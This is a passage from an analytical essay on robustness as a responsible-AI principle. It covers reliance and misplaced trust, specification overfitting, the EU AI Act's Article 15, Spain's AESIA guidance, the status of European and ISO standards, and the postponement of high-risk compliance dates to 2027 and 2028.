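On this argument, fairness, safety and accountability each need to be robust, and robust accuracy can't replace them. A bank's model might stay as accurate overall through a recession while becoming much less fair to one group. Robustness is then a condition on each of the other principles, so someone might ask why it is listed separately. One practical reason is that, without a separate entry, a developer could check every other principle under normal conditions and consider the work finished. Another is that Baker and Xiang's six principles don't include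 accuracy, so ordinary good performance also falls under robustness.

Jensen and colleagues add that robustness gets too little attention, although it is often easier to achieve than fairness or safety, which are more subjective. This is only partly right, because measuring robustness can also require subjective choices. An engineer can measure how much accuracy a system loses in fog without defining fairness, but has to choose a definition before measuring whether the system stays fair in fog.

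### Grounds for relying on a system

The third argument concerns people who depend on a system, such as a doctor who uses its diagnoses or a passenger in a driverless car:

1. People often rely on a system without being able to check its individual outputs.
2. They decide whether to rely on it mainly from how it has behaved so far.
3. Past behaviour is a good guide only if it holds up when conditions change.
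4. Those who invite others to rely on a system must not let them down without warning.

Developers must therefore make the system's behaviour robust to perturbations or warn people when it will not be. They need the option of warning because Hornischer's theorem shows that requiring the same robustness everywhere would rule out most useful classifiers.

Users can't easily tell for themselves when a system might fail. Jensen and colleagues cite findings that people often trust automated systems too much, even systems only meant to assist them. Operators also find it extremely difficult to predict which changes will harm performance. Systems based on modern machine learning can fail abruptly after a seemingly minor change, and may be "confidently wrong" when they do.

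Greater robustness can make this misplaced trust worse. Suppose a driver-assistance system fails once in 100 trips. Drivers stay alert and correct 95% of the failures, which leaves 50 uncorrected failures in 100,000 trips. An improved version fails once in 1,000 trips, but drivers pay less attention and correct 40% of the failures. That leaves 60 uncorrected failures, so the roads are slightly more dangerous even though the system fails a tenth as often.

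The reliance argument still holds despite this example, but robustness alone is not enough. Developers also need to tell people where the system's limits are and help them take over when it reaches those limits.

### Robust systems with bad purposes

Robustness can make a harmful system more harmful, so it seems strange to call it a principle of responsible AI. For example, a camera network that recognises protesters at night, in fog and behind masks is more robust than one that works only in daylight, but it is also worse for the protesters.

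The reply is that robustness is one requirement among several. The three arguments give reasons to make a worthwhile system robust, but they don't imply that every robust system is worthwhile. The EU group's formula requires a system to be lawful and ethical as well as robust. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, EU law also bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, however robust the system is.

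This reply succeeds, but it means that a good robustness score does not by itself count morally in a system's favor. It also suggests that reviewers should ask whether a system's purpose is acceptable before anyone spends money on making it robust to conditions such as fog.

### Is robustness only a technical quality?

Robustness might be an engineering requirement rather than an ethical principle. We would call a bridge that withstands a storm well built, but not virtuous, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI system.

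The same objection would remove fairness from the list, however, because virtues belong to people. A classifier with equal error rates for two groups is no more virtuous than the bridge. These lists describe what systems should be like, and responsibility lies with the people who build and use them. The frameworks are not always clear about this. Baker and Xiang found that five governments, including those of Japan and Australia, hold people accountable for AI, while the EU group and the UK focus on holding the AI accountable.

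Deciding what should stay stable is also an ethical choice. Jensen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that keeps its delivery times steady by driving the same way whatever the light, temperature or road. Another car keeps its safety steady by slowing down when snow or leaves hide the road. A third learns from experience how windblown dust affects its braking and adjusts. All three can count as robust. Engineers can measure how well each one does, but they can't determine by measurement whether punctual deliveries matter more than pedestrian safety.

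The objection is still partly right about companies that present ordinary quality control as an ethical achievement. If a shop's search engine fails on misspelled words, customers get poor service but nobody is wronged. Robustness becomes a matter of responsibility when a failure would harm people who have a right to be protected from that harm.

### When the measure replaces the aim

A principle such as robustness is too general to test directly, so developers and regulators have to replace it with something they can measure. Improving the score can then become the aim. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "specification overfitting" in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. It occurs when a system improves on an added measure, such as a robustness score, at the expense of its main task or of the broader requirement behind the measure.

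Suppose a hospital requires that a classifier's accuracy fall by no more than 5 points on a new scanner. The classifier scores 92% on the old scanner and 84% on the new one, so it fails. Its developer retrains it to make the drop as small as possible, and it now scores 88% and 84%. The drop is now 4 points, so the classifier passes, but it is worse for patients on the old scanner and no better for patients on the new one.

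Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that used such added measures. In 62, researchers tried to improve the measure, and in 48 they studied how this affected other measures. But 59 papers gave no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for improving the system overall. The survey favoured highly cited papers, so it may not represent the whole field.

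The problem affects every principle that people try to measure, including fairness, so it is a better reason to use several measures than to drop robustness in particular. The retrained classifier would have failed a requirement of at least 90% accuracy on the old scanner. Developers can learn to satisfy several measures too, so hospitals also need tests that the developers have not seen, and someone has to examine actual failures.

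### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns robustness from a principle into a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides who gets credit or assists in surgery. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the duty.

The first paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three "throughout their lifecycle". The second requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how its developers measured it.

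Under the fourth paragraph, which covers robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its environment, particularly through contact with people or other systems. This is broader than robustness to external perturbations because it includes faults inside the system. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must take technical and organisational measures. For an X-ray classifier, a technical measure might be a program that detects damaged image files, and an organisational measure might be a rule about whom staff should call when the program finds one.

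The paragraph mentions redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. For instance, a hospital could have a second server, or send X-rays to a radiologist when the classifier is unavailable.

It also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one college, it will never receive data on how well they would have worked, so it has no evidence with which to correct the mistake.

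The fifth paragraph covers deliberate attacks, including the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act uses "robustness" for protection against unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for protection against intentional ones. Much of what computer scientists call adversarial robustness therefore counts as cybersecurity under the Act.

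### What the article leaves open

The Act does not define robustness and seems to require two different levels of it. A system that is "as resilient as possible" may have to be much more robust than one with an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading the stricter phrase as an explanation of the looser one. Other articles also limit what "possible" requires by taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art and by permitting some remaining risk, so a hospital would not have to spend its whole budget on preventing one more error in a million.

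Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers owe a higher duty of care for errors and faults because they have more control over them than over attackers. That is plausible for a server failure, but providers control neither the weather nor attackers. They can control how well they prepare for both, and a bank can foresee attacks on its fraud detector more easily than many accidents.

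The meaning of "consistently" is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric such as accuracy varies over time, but they don't specify how much variation to allow. The separate requirement for accuracy is still needed because a system can perform consistently badly.

Providers may also be able to choose a measure that makes their system look good. They could report a small loss of accuracy, for example, and leave out a large relative rise in errors. Nolte and colleagues call for research on such "robustness hacking". They also note that most researchers test models, while the law covers whole systems, including sensors, databases and user interfaces.

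The explicit rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn. Yet a bank's loan model can change how applicants behave even if the bank never updates it. Nolte and colleagues think the general requirement of consistent performance may still cover such cases.

The largest gap concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The most powerful of them must have adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make them robust against accidental disturbances. If a company builds such a model into an exam-scoring system, the system must meet Article 15, so the company may be responsible for weaknesses that only the model's developer can repair.

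### The Spanish regulator's guide

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives providers more detail but is not legally binding. It divides the assessment of robustness into six steps: set requirements and measures, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step needs correcting.

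One of AESIA's examples is a system that judges whether complaints to the police are false. Small changes of wording shouldn't affect the result, and labelling a true complaint as false is especially serious because the police may then not deal with it properly. The provider therefore randomly changes 5% of the words in a set of complaints and measures how the results vary. This test is useful, but someone has to check that the altered complaints still mean the same thing, as with automatic paraphrases.

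Another example involves both robustness and fairness. A system that recommends employees for promotion draws on several databases, and a fault in one of them can leave some employees with incomplete records and worse evaluations. AESIA's solution is to alert staff to employees with less information than average, and to produce a second ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on other employees' records. The alert seems safer than the second ranking, because employees with incomplete records may differ from the others.

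AESIA also wants providers to document minimum robustness values and to alert a person when a system falls below them. If nobody responds within a safe time, the system should shut itself down. Stopping isn't always the safest response, and AESIA also recommends planning so that failures do as little damage as possible.

The guide goes further than the wording of Article 15 by advising providers to treat a system they retrain periodically like one that learns continuously. This is sensible, because biased outputs can enter the training data in both cases.

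### Standards for showing compliance

The AI Act leaves most technical detail to European standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if the Commission accepts one, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Authorities can still challenge that presumption.

Roth and colleagues think this arrangement assumes that every requirement has a measure that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the measure won't make it worse overall. Both assumptions are doubtful for robustness, since reasonable measures can rank the same models in opposite orders and adversarial training often reduces ordinary accuracy. The Act provides some protection, because Article 15 also requires accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues point out that the rules on risk management call for an "appropriate balance" between measures. But if a standard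 is badly designed, Roth and colleagues expect that people harmed by a system that meets it will find it much harder to win compensation.

The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. That October, the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), described a decision to speed up the work as an "exceptional and temporary measure". The two bodies had published a standard on quality management by July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal.

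Work on a robustness standard is further behind. AESIA expected a draft called prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and the Luxembourg sheet's list of major European projects included none on robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, records that work on separate parts for robustness and accuracy began only on 4 August 2026. A full draft on deliberate attacks was already out for comment in May, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Providers may therefore get an agreed way to show that their systems resist attacks before they get one to show that their systems can handle fog or faulty data.

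International standards are more advanced, but they cover only neural networks, not whole systems. The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. The second, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. A third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO closed voting on it on 28 April 2026. Meeting these standards does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

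### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Late standards were one of the reasons for the delay to Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also blames the slow creation of national authorities, and warns that keeping the original date would have greatly increased costs. It moved the requirements for high-risk systems as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
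|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no provider has had to comply with Article 15. Work on the robustness standard began 16 months before the first of the new compliance dates. Those dates are fixed, so the duty will apply even if the standard is not ready, in which case the Commission can issue its own specifications.

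The regulation also changes which products Article 15 will cover directly. The EU's machinery law will set equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, such as factory robots, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For some other products, the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where existing product law protects people at least as well.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it may discourage them from improving robustness, because retraining an old system to cope with new conditions could end its exemption.
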